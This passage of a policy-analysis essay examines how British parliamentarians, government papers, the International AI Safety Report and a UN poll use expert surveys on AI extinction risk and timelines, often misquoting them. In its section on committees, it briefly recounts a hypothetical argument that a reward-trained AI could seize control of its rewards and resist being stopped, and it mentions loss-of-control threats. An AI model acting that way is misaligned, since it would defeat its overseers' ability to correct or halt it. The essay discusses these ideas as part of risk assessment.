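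None of this includes a survey figure, although at least four of the six surveys in the office's notes, even Michie's, included a question about the danger. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered Michie's question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial and a few chose "overwhelming". The 2022 AI Impacts results would have supported the claim about "many experts", but they would also have shown that many others saw a larger risk.

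The sentence about many experts has no footnote, and the notes around it are unreliable. In the web edition, the note numbers in this chapter are one too high. The note on the worry that existential risk distracts from present harms therefore leads to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* instead of the entry before it, a article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna that fits the claim. Mitchell's post is cited again among the sources for calls to make the risk a global priority, even though it tries to debunk the best-known statistic behind such calls.

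### One number, two reactions

The annex ends with a probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to turn percentages into words. On this yardstick, 0–5% is a "remote chance", 10–20% is "highly unlikely", 25–35% is "unlikely" and 40–50% is a "realistic possibility". The office does not apply the yardstick to any survey, but the table below applies it to survey figures available at the time.

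| Survey figure | Phrase on the yardstick |
|---|---|
| 5%, median for an extremely bad outcome (AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022) | Remote chance |
| 10%, median for extinction or similar through loss of control (AI Impacts, 2022) | Highly unlikely |
| 18%, mean for existential catastrophe (Müller and Bostrom) | Highly unlikely |
| 31%, mean for a bad or extremely bad outcome (Müller and Bostrom) | Unlikely |
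| 48%, share of respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more (AI Impacts, 2022) | None, because it is a share of people and not a probability |

Of the two medians that politicians and journalists quote most, 5% is the highest figure that counts on the yardstick as a "remote chance", and 10% is the lowest that counts as "highly unlikely". The yardstick has no phrase for figures in between. Only a small shift in answers may separate the two medians, but it would have changed the official wording.

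The figures alarmed the people who collected them, although both phrases sound reassuring. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls a 5% guess from scientists about their own project "worthy of special note", although it says the guess might turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities. Grace called both the 5% and the 10% "very high" in 2022. When a reporter asked her whether the 5% was good or bad news, she answered, "I think it's totally bad news", according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024).

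Grace and the intelligence analysts can both be right, because the yardstick measures only how likely an event is, not how bad it would be. A 5% chance that the marquee will collapse on the guests at a garden party is as remote as a 5% chance of drizzle, but only the risk of collapse is a reason to move the party.

The office writes in its executive summary that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". Most readers will take this to mean that the threat is hardly worth worrying about, but on the yardstick printed in the same document, the phrase means a chance of 10–20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the same range to Hinton as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The office probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense and not as a figure, since its main text describes the experts' view as "very low likelihood".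 Still, a campaigner could accurately report that a government paper's phrase for the risk corresponds to at least a one in ten chance.

An intelligence analyst advising a minister would describe a probability just above 10% as "highly unlikely", but the same figure can sound alarming when stated as a number. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios, many people saw his post as either a communications disaster or a calculated attempt to market the company through fear.

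The yardstick would also have changed the impression left by the main discussion paper. Its claim that researchers saw a "greater than 10% chance" of human-level AI by 2035 makes the date sound worryingly close. The underlying figures were 10.8% and 14.1%, so in the yardstick's terms the claim would be "human-level AI is highly unlikely by 2035".

### Five scenarios for 2030

The office relies much more on scenarios than on surveys. It developed five scenarios for 2030 with help from more than 30 experts in industry and academia. Each scenario combines different assumptions about what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

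- In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers release highly capable agents that criminals and terrorists can also use.
- In "AI disrupts the workforce", narrower systems automate enough jobs to cause a public backlash.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems feed a wave of fraud and other misuse.
- In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a large company releases a system that it calls AGI, and nobody is sure that the safety tests work.
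- In "AI disappoints", progress is slow and investors move on.

The surveys contribute almost nothing to the scenarios. Every scenario ends ten years before the office's range of dates begins, and only the fourth involves anything like human-level AI. The surveys that the discussion paper cites put the chance of such AI by 2030 at about 5% to 7%. The office could still include the fourth scenario because it was testing policies rather than predicting events, which it could do without estimating the scenario's probability.

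The office also writes that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a system can be dangerous without matching people at everything. Neither this argument nor the claim that experts disagree about AGI depends on the sentence with 2040 and 2068, since the consultation is enough to show the disagreement. The surveys therefore matter less here than in the discussion paper, where they helped to show that very capable systems might arrive fairly soon.

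The office assigned the scenarios no probabilities, and it deliberately left out any largely benign future because it wanted to test how policymakers would cope with difficult ones. A minister who reads the five scenarios may assume that each has a one-in-five chance and that a good outcome has none. Someone dividing a budget between retraining workers and preparing for a possible AGI needs at least a rough idea of whether job losses or AGI is more likely by 2030. The surveys could have supplied a rough figure for AGI, but not for the job losses in the second scenario, which does not require human-level AI.

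## Debates and committee inquiries in the UK Parliament

On 24 July 2023, the day before Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the US Senate, the House of Lords debated advanced AI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spent most of his five minutes on the risk of human extinction. He asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if the engineers who designed it gave it a 5% chance of crashing. He called the question "well-known" but did not name a survey (Hansard, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

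Much of the expert opinion peers have quoted since then is equally hard to trace. In three Lords debates in January and February 2026, speakers cited experts on the danger or timing of advanced AI at least eight times, but only one speaker mentioned a survey of AI researchers.

### The aeroplane and its engineers

The plane comparison was at least four months old. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened a New York Times essay by describing a plane whose engineers were split, with half of them giving it a 10% chance of crashing, and then cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey. In Kelsey Piper's version, which Bengio quoted in his Senate testimony, experts disagree about whether a plane will land safely.

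Fairfax lowered the risk in the essay's version from 10% to 5%, which made the comparison more accurate, because 5% was the median for an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts also prefers the lower figure when it summarises its own work, writing that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. But Fairfax also dropped the word "half", so his engineers sound unanimous. A passenger who knew the engineers disagreed would probably still stay off the plane, but the omission hides how divided the researchers were. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more.

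The respondents had published conference papers on many different subjects, and in the earlier surveys about four in five worked in academia. They were not the engineers of any particular machine. A closer comparison would be asking people who wrote about gliders in 1900 whether airliners would be safe, because nobody had designed the human-level machine the respondents were asked to imagine.

A plane also flies many times, and with a 5% risk on every flight, it would more likely than not have crashed by its fourteenth. The researchers were estimating a single risk spread over the whole future, which is much less dangerous than a 5% risk that recurs every day. On the other hand, people can learn from the wreckage of a plane and build a better one, and humanity could not do that after its own extinction.

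In 2023 Fairfax wanted regular risk assessments, outside audits, public consultation, incident reporting and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He did not ask for a ban, although the obvious answer to his aeroplane question, "no", suggests that nobody should build the machine. His proposals resemble safety inspections more than a ban on flying, and they do not depend on the aeroplane comparison because they would be worth having even if the risk were 1%.

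He used the comparison mainly against people who call such fears scaremongering, and accused them of defending their commercial interests. A named survey would have served him better, since most of the researchers surveyed had no AI product to sell. He instead relied on individuals, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI, who saw an even chance that by 2025 AI systems would be able to design, write and distribute all but the most complex apps by themselves. The Lords could check that forecast two years later because it had a deadline, but no one can check the 5% in the same way.

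### What the Lords Library gave peers to quote

None of the first 14 speakers in the 2023 debate named a survey of AI researchers (Hansard, 2023). One reason may be the briefing that the House of Lords Library (2023) had prepared for them six days earlier. It gives many figures on jobs and companies, including the consultancy PwC's forecast that 7% of UK jobs would face a high risk of automation within five years, about 18% within ten and just under 30% within twenty. It gives no figure for existential risk, which comes last in a list of 15 dangers taken from a futurist's article on the Forbes website.

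Lord Bilimoria, a former president of the employers' group CBI, seems to have followed the Library briefing closely. He listed its first 14 dangers in the same order and then called the existential risk frightening. He also repeated PwC's 7% figure but left out the five-year limit and the 30% figure, so a listener could easily have taken 7% as the total share of jobs at risk. If the briefing had included a survey median, someone would probably have quoted that too.

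To show expert concern, the Library instead cited a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 "experts, researchers and backers" called for a pause of at least six months on giant AI systems. It also cited an objection from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, which feared that bad actors would ignore a pause and gain an advantage.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, went further and contrasted two letters. According to Hansard, he pointed out that 1,000 technologists had called for a moratorium in March and another 1,000 had described AI as a force for good in July. The organisers of a letter count only the people who agree with it, so the matching totals are not good evidence that the field was evenly split. The two statements are also compatible, since someone could believe that AI will do a great deal of good and still want developers to stop for six months. A survey would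 have shown much better how opinion was divided.

Ravensdale, who had proposed the debate, cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who justified large investments against climate change by pointing to unlikely but disastrous outcomes. He wanted the government to treat superintelligence the same way. This argument did not need a poll, because it requires only that the probability is not negligible and the loss is enormous. A survey median of 5% would have strengthened it, but Ravensdale's main proposals, a public research body for AI and legal backing for the government's regulatory principles, were useful for other reasons as well.

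Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied, did not address the 5% figure. He said that some risks, such as superintelligence, "may be difficult to quantify and measure", and promised that new central functions in government would identify and monitor AI risks, including the existential risks Fairfax had raised (Hansard, 2023).

Camrose was less hesitant to cite numbers about jobs. He cited a World Economic Forum report in which 25% of organisations expected AI to lead to job losses and 50% expected it to create job growth. These are also forecasts, and employers may be no better at predicting employment than AI researchers are at predicting extinction. The percentages are also shares of organisations, not jobs. If one company plans to cut 1,000 posts and two others plan to add ten each, twice as many employers expect growth as losses, but the net result is 980 fewer jobs. The figures therefore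 cannot show that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, although Camrose claimed only that it had the potential to.

### One person short of a majority

In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to artificial superintelligence (ASI) causing an outcome as bad as human extinction (Hansard, 2026). He was supporting a call by the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath for an international moratorium on ASI. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, a post by lovkush about the debate, reproduces the claim.

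The word "majority" is narrowly wrong. On the 2022 question about losing control of AI, 81 of 162 respondents, exactly half, put the probability at 10% or more. The share was below half on the other 2022 questions. It was 48% on the question that went to everyone, and it must have been below 50% among the 149 people who answered the extinction question without loss of control, because their median was 5%.

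Some critics of the figure have exaggerated in the other direction. Sundin gives the survey a "response rate of 4 percent", apparently by dividing the 162 answers to one question by the 4,271 people contacted. But AI Impacts showed that question to only some of the respondents, so the number of answers to it can't be used to calculate the survey's response rate, which was 17%.

Strasburger described the outcome more accurately than most people who have used the figure. The survey question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and his phrase "as bad as human extinction" can include both. Sundin quotes two less careful versions. Harris wrote that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would "go extinct", and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote of AI "causing human extinction".

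The change from advanced AI to superintelligence matters more. Strasburger defined ASI as AI far superior to the best human brains. The loss-of-control question covered advanced AI in general, so a respondent could have been worried about a less capable system that controlled weapons or power grids. The question also did not ask respondents to assume that anyone would build ASI. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that somebody builds it and a 50% chance of extinction if they do would answer 10%, but the figure that matters for a debate on banning ASI is 50%. Another researcher could also answer 10% because he is certain that ASI is coming and thinks it will probably be safe. Their survey answers would be identical, although a moratorium would do far more good if the first researcher is right.

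Strasburger's use of the 2022 survey is also odd. The results of the 2023 survey had been public for two years and came from nearly four times as many people. He could even have cited a majority from it, since 51% of the 661 people who answered its loss-of-control question put the risk at 10% or more. But the share was between 38% and 47% on the three other questions, and he would have had to explain leaving them out. He probably did not compare the two surveys. The 2022 figure had become a popular talking point in 2023, before there was a newer one, and people tend to keep repeating such claims after newer data comes out.

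He then said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggested a 5% to 20% probability of an existential catastrophe, but this figure has no identifiable source. He may have meant reviews of expert views. The range is plausible as a summary of averages, since it includes both the 5% median and the 16.2% mean from the 2023 survey, but individual answers varied far more widely.

### Whether 1% is enough

Strasburger then returned to aviation and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable there. If 1% is enough to justify a moratorium, it matters little whether the right figure is 5% or 10%, or whether 81 people are a majority. The 2% median in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues would also be high enough. However, the superforecasters in the study by Karger and colleagues gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is below his threshold. With a 1% threshold, the choice between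 estimates from AI researchers and estimates from people with a good forecasting record matters more than the choice between two rounds of the same survey.

This was also a far larger request than the research the UK government had called for in 2023. Strasburger considered a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope". His case would be noticeably weaker without the survey, which was the only named source for his claim that the risk was "not even near zero". But it would not fail, because he had other support, including warnings from the heads of AI companies and several accounts of how a superintelligent system might escape control.

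Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted almost the same number but reached the opposite conclusion. He said serious and knowledgeable people talked about risks of "10% or so", which he called pretty significant. But he thought superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, and he was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than the West. He therefore opposed a one-sided moratorium and wanted heavy investment in monitoring, checking that systems share human goals, and a kill switch to offer to the rest of the world.

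Other peers also disagreed mainly about what was possible. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but did not expect one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Lord Patel favoured regulation in cooperation with other countries. A better survey of AI researchers would hardly have changed their minds, because those researchers are not experts on treaties. Strasburger himself conceded that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce.

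Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not address Strasburger's or Markham's figures or say whether the government would support a moratorium. She described the AI Security Institute, a government body that had by then tested more than 30 models, and a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control. She also defended the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and declined to speculate about new legislation.

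### A chief executive's 10% to 25%

Fairfax had raised the subject again on 8 January 2026, when he told the Lords that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25% (Hansard, 2026). This is the personal estimate of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and is two to five times the 5% survey median that matches the figure Fairfax gave in 2023. Fairfax did not say when Amodei gave the estimate or how he worded it. Nobody in the debate cited a survey of AI researchers.

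When an AI company gives an estimate that warns about its own product, the warning can be persuasive because the company seems to be speaking against its own interest. Baroness Cass said in the same debate, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". In 2023 Fairfax had dismissed reassurances because the people giving them had money at stake. He was right that a warning is usually more credible than a reassurance from the same company. But some people think that AI companies also use frightening forecasts as marketing, so a chief executive's warning can be self-interested too. An academic's estimate avoids much of this problem.

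Fairfax was now citing a higher probability and making stronger demands. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and promote an international ban. This is much closer to the "no" that his question about the aeroplane invited. The probability matters for such a policy, and a listener who doubted Amodei's judgement would have had little other basis for accepting the number. Fairfax did have other evidence that the danger was real, including a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control, and the 2023 statement on extinction signed by leading scientists and company heads.

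Several speakers may have drawn on the same material. Fairfax and Hunt both thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. Lord Goldsmith on 8 January and Clement-Jones on 29 January both quoted Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Such help is not improper, and peers with a few minutes to speak need it, but it makes their speeches less independent than they sound.

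### By 2030, or between 2040 and 2045

The dates in these debates were as varied as the probabilities. Speakers used "AGI" loosely for AI at about the human level.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Event | Timing | Experts cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Leong, for the government | AGI | Could be by 2030 | "Some experts" |
| 29 January | Lord Clement-Jones | Superintelligence | Could be within five to ten years | "Many experts" |
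| 3 February | Lord Leong | AI that exceeds human capabilities | Could be by 2030 | "Some experts" |
| 3 February | Lord Ranger of Northwood | AGI, "the singularity" | 2040 to 2045, if at all | "Most experts" |

These statements may all be compatible, since some experts can expect 2030 while most expect a later date. They are also too vague to test; for example, Leong could justify "some experts" by naming two people.

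Leong's forecast became bolder in less than four weeks. On 8 January, he said AGI might arrive by 2030. On 3 February, when Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence, he gave the same year for AI that could exceed human capabilities. Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" in the next couple of years, which turned a possibility that some experts saw for 2030 into an expectation for about 2028. Hansard (2026) shows no correction by Leong. Senator Blumenthal had shortened his witnesses' forecasts in a similar way in 2023, but Bengio corrected him.

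Lord Ranger, a Conservative, claimed that most experts predict general AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. He gave no source, and none of the main surveys reports that range. The closest match is the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but AI Impacts published it seven months after he spoke. The 2023 survey gave 2047, just outside the range. The 2040 date could come from Müller and Bostrom's older survey. The 2045 date may come from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who long ago predicted that the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation beyond recognition, would arrive that year. Ranger also used the word "singularity", which makes this explanation more likely but does not prove it.

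Even a median of 2042 would not show that most respondents chose a date within the same six years. His "if at all" is better supported, because every large survey includes some people, usually a small minority, who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive.

Ranger, who declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of more than 200 small British AI companies, wanted to set general AI aside to ask how such companies could win government contracts. The Congressional Research Service had used the phrase "many decades" in much the same way in 2018, to set general AI aside. Ranger's question did not depend on when general AI would arrive, and Leong answered it without commenting on the date.

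The House of Lords Library's briefing for the 8 January debate was more careful than most of the speeches. It contains no survey figures and no date for general AI. According to the Library, experts agree that AI systems cannot currently undermine human control, but disagree about "when, if ever" this will become a significant risk. The Library says it is uncertain how quickly such abilities might develop, citing the Government Office for Science's 2023 annex. It omits the annex's range of 2040 to 2068, which a briefing on loss of control did not need.

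Camrose, by then in opposition, said another reason for the confusion was that governments, companies and researchers all used "AGI" to mean different things. He put an agreed definition first among his three requirements for keeping advanced AI safe. Such a definition would also make it easier to compare the dates that peers quote.

Ministers gave nearly the same reply to all these forecasts. Leong on 8 January and Lloyd on 29 January each said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. Leong added that it might be less than five. This is true and consistent with every published survey, but it committed the government to very little. A minister who had accepted even a 10% chance of general AI by 2030 would have had to explain why the legislation Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto had still not appeared.

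### Arguments and timescales in the committees

Select committees have more time than peers in a debate and can question witnesses about their reasons. On 25 January 2023 the Commons Science and Technology Committee heard from the Oxford researchers Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. Cohen compared an AI system that learns from rewards to a dog that learns from treats. The dog behaves well until it finds where its owner keeps the treats, and then it has no reason to obey. A sufficiently capable system might likewise seize control of its own rewards and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

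The argument describes how a disaster could happen, something Tim van Erven found missing from the AI Impacts questionnaire. Members could ask whether real AI systems are enough like the dog, or whether an owner could lock the cupboard, but they could not have examined a median in this way. However, the story gives no probability, and a vivid mechanism can make an unlikely event seem likely. That August, the committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

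Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told the House in July 2023 that the committee's inquiry would examine how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were likely to develop over the next three years. She wanted to separate hype from reality and warned that scaremongering could distract from present risks and opportunities.

The committee reported in 2024, and peers debated its findings that November. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Strasburger points to paragraph 154, where the committee saw a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risks but did not expect them within three years.

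The surveys are consistent with that judgement. Three years after the report is 2027, by which time the averaged curve from the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of HLMI. Multiplying that by the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome gives 0.5%, and most of that harm would come after 2027. The calculation is crude because it combines summaries of different people's answers, but the result is small and above zero.

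"Non-zero" is a weak finding because it could mean one in a billion or one in three. Strasburger seems to have wanted a stronger claim. Fourteen months later, he told the Lords that the probabilities were "not zero" and "not even near zero", and this time he cited the 2022 survey.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also took evidence on advanced AI, including from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control superintelligence. In one session, members heard that they had "a very hard job" separating today's problems, such as privacy, biased algorithms and unemployment, from existential risks. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI and work, told them that the short answer to whether big technology companies could regulate themselves was no. He based his longer answer on conversations with regulators and people in the industry, not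 on a survey.

In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The case for either can rest on harms that people already suffer, such as being refused a job by a biased algorithm, whether the chance of extinction is 10% or zero.

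## The International AI Safety Report and surveys run by international bodies

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI Impacts released its 2023 survey results four months before the interim edition, so the writing team could use them from the start. The report's section on loss of control cites the survey for a point about timing but omits its results on loss of control itself.

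Each edition of the report has a disclaimer that distinguishes its findings from the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio. A sentence from the report is not his individual estimate, even when people cite it under his name.

### A citation without a figure

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The report says worries about losing control of AI had become more prominent partly because "a subset of researchers now believe" that advanced AI agents, which plan and pursue goals with little supervision, could arrive sooner than previously thought.

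That sentence has three supporting references, including the preprint on the 2023 AI Impacts survey and Bengio's written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. The passage does not give the survey's sample size, question, date or caveats, so a reader cannot tell that one reference reports the views of 2,778 people and another those of the report's chair.

The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This change does not show that a "subset" had changed their minds, because at least 2,040 of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022. HLMI is also a higher standard than an agent would have to meet to escape control, which might take only narrower skills such as breaking into computers and persuading people to help it.

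Later in the same section, the report calls the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". As evidence of concern, it mentions that several hundred AI researchers signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, though it notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The preprint it had already cited included a question that explicitly referred to loss of control, and 661 people answered it.

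The team explains its restraint by writing that expert opinion can offer some guidance while there is little research on the risk, "but it cannot replace research". The principle is sensible, but it applies to signatures as much as to survey results.

The International AI Safety Report describes a different survey much more fully in its chapter on jobs. That survey covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, and around 80% of the workers who used AI said that it had improved their performance. The report gives no such description of the survey of AI researchers, which needed it more because the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, while the workers were describing their own experience.

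The omission is stranger given the team's own criteria for a high-quality source, which include a clear description of the methods and their limitations. Grace and colleagues describe both, but readers of the interim edition have to look up reference 488 to find those descriptions.

### Trends, tests and forecasting panels

The interim edition's section on the pace of progress starts from measurements and contains no survey of experts. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and if this continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023. Three years of fourfold growth gives a 64-fold increase, which is within that range.

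However, this trend measures the computing power used to develop models, while the AI Impacts survey asks researchers to predict what AI will be able to do. A minister who knows that developers will use 64 times as much computing power still has to guess how capable the resulting models will be. Experts disagree about this. According to the report, some believe that more computing power and modest new ideas could produce systems at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others think that current methods lack essentials such as common sense and causal reasoning, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take many years. A survey could have shown how many researchers held each view.

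The next edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), extends the projection to 10,000 times the computing power of 2023 by 2030. After the team finished writing on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

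The note shows why tests might suit such a report better than surveys. Bengio could include a result that was a few weeks old, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the survey answers it collected that same December. The note also shows that experts can be too cautious about progress, at least on a single test. But Bengio warned that there was no public information yet about how well o3 did real work, and a survey respondent who expected human-level machines in the 2040s might have seen no reason to change that date.

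Bengio writes in his foreword to the February 2026 edition that he wanted to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts, so the team used new work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to the report, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier.

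| Edition | Contributing experts | Outlook for progress | Evidence about the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 75 | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Computing power for training up 40 to 100 times from 2023 to the end of 2026, if trends continue |
| January 2025 | 96 | Anything from slow to extremely rapid | Computing power up about 100 times by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030, if trends continue; test results |
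| February 2026 | More than 100 | By 2030, a slowdown or plateau, the current pace or a dramatic acceleration | Length of tasks; scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute |

The evidence became more specific over the three editions, but the range of expected outcomes stayed almost as wide. Precise measurements of past trends don't settle the disagreement, which is about whether those trends will continue.

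In 2026, after the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported a panel's forecasts of when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

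Anyone will be able to check these forecasts, though people may disagree about whether a given event fulfils one. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Whether that counts depends on whether cutting off foreigners restricts a "public release" and whether the government acted for safety reasons.

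The institute also collected the forecasters' reasons, which help explain a gap between their estimates. Some attributed a larger share of all catastrophic risk to AI because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Others gave AI a smaller share because they counted the main non-AI dangers separately. The two groups could expect the same disasters and differ only in which ones they attribute to AI.

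### What "some experts" leaves out

The International AI Safety Report sorts experts into groups when it has no number for expert opinion. The May 2024 edition said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and some saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The January 2025 edition changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" and limited the sentence to "the next several years".

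Taken literally, that is a considerable change, because a deadline can only lower a probability. Anyone who went from "low" with no deadline to "modest" within several years had become much more worried. But readers cannot tell whether experts changed their minds or an editor preferred a different adjective. Asking the same question in two survey rounds would have shown whether opinion had moved.

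The wording also doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The sentence would be true if 96 of 100 experts considered loss of control implausible, two considered it likely and two saw a modest risk. It would also be true if 96 considered it likely and the other four were split between the remaining views. A legislator would want to know which case is closer to the facts.

Some of the groups may overlap. According to the interim edition's summary, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". One person can think a slowdown most likely and still think rapid progress possible. The UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley had the same problem.

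Still, a description in words has advantages over a median. It shows that experts hold very different views, whereas a median of 10% could come from a field in which everyone answers 10% or one in which nearly half answer 0% and nearly half answer 90%. It is also harder to misquote "some experts" as "half of AI researchers".

A written report can also include people whom a survey misses. Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because of its wording, but he was a senior adviser for all three editions of the international report. He could raise objections with the writers, who could then rephrase a sentence. A survey team can't change its question for one respondent without making the answers impossible to compare.

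Written explanations add most to survey figures when they give the reason for a disagreement. Bengio and the writing team explain that experts often differ about the risks because they have different expectations about which steps society will take to limit them and how well those steps will work. For example, two hypothetical researchers might agree that AI would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe if nobody restrained its developers. If one expects governments to prevent three quarters of that risk and the other expects them to do nothing, their survey answers will be 10% and 40%.

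A survey would record a large disagreement about AI between two respondents who disagree only about what governments will do. The respondent who answers 10% assumes that governments will act, so a minister who took that figure as a reason to do nothing would remove the assumption that made it so low. The medians from the AI Impacts surveys don't show how much government action the respondents had in mind.

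The interim edition also has a page that names dissenters. Members of the advisory panel, nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, could ask the team to record any remaining disagreement. The page records only the views of Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. Naming him is more informative than citing "some experts", because readers can ask him why he objected. But he held only one of 32 seats, and members who said nothing may have been content, busy or polite, so the page is a poor measure of how many others agreed with him.

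### How much the report's findings needed a survey

None of the key findings in the January 2025 edition contains a figure from a survey of AI researchers. The central finding is what Bengio and the writing team call an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early, on little evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. This dilemma exists whether the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 10%. The 2026 edition also describes it.

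The International AI Safety Report relies more on evidence from tests and actual incidents, which does not depend on surveys such as those by AI Impacts. The 2025 edition reports that one AI company raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium" after new results. The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons.

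However, "experts disagree" is itself a claim about what experts think, and it appears in the main findings of both the 2024 and 2025 editions. As evidence, the contributors write that they continue to disagree on several questions. This shows disagreement only among people whom governments and the organisers chose, so a survey of a wider group would have been better support. The finding holds without one, because the published surveys and the public arguments between prominent researchers all show disagreement too.

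The report also has less need for precise numbers because none of its three editions recommends specific policies. The interim edition comes closest in its conclusion, which states that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend money on understanding and addressing the risks. A small probability of a very large loss is enough to support this, as it was for the UK government's call for research in 2023.

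### The UN's poll on AI risks

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also commissioned a poll of experts, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The United Nations published the responses in one annex and the results of an "opportunity scan" in another. The body asked about AI's dangers and benefits in separate exercises, so the results do not show how an expert would weigh one against the other.

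In its online introduction, the United Nations calls the poll the "most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise" on AI risks. Horizon scanning means looking for problems before they become serious. Its main purpose is to avoid missing any, so it makes sense to ask people from many regions and professions, even if they do not represent any defined population. A danger that only one respondent in a hundred notices may be the most valuable result. But because the respondents do not represent a defined population, a percentage from such a poll describes only the people who replied, and a speaker who presents it as the view of "the world's AI experts" overstates it.

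According to the UN, the advisory body's consultations involved more than 2,000 participants, 18 detailed discussions with leading experts, over 50 consultation sessions and more than 250 written submissions. None of these figures is the number of people who answered the poll, so it would also be a mistake to write that "2,000 experts told the UN" how dangerous AI is.

The advisory body's proposals probably depended little on the poll. They include a network to build skills, a global fund for AI, a framework for sharing data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Countries that lack computers and trained staff would have reason to want most of these even if every respondent had called the risks negligible. The poll is more relevant to whether the world needs an international AI agency, which the body raises as a question. A new agency with powers over dangerous systems would be hard to justify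 if experts saw little danger.

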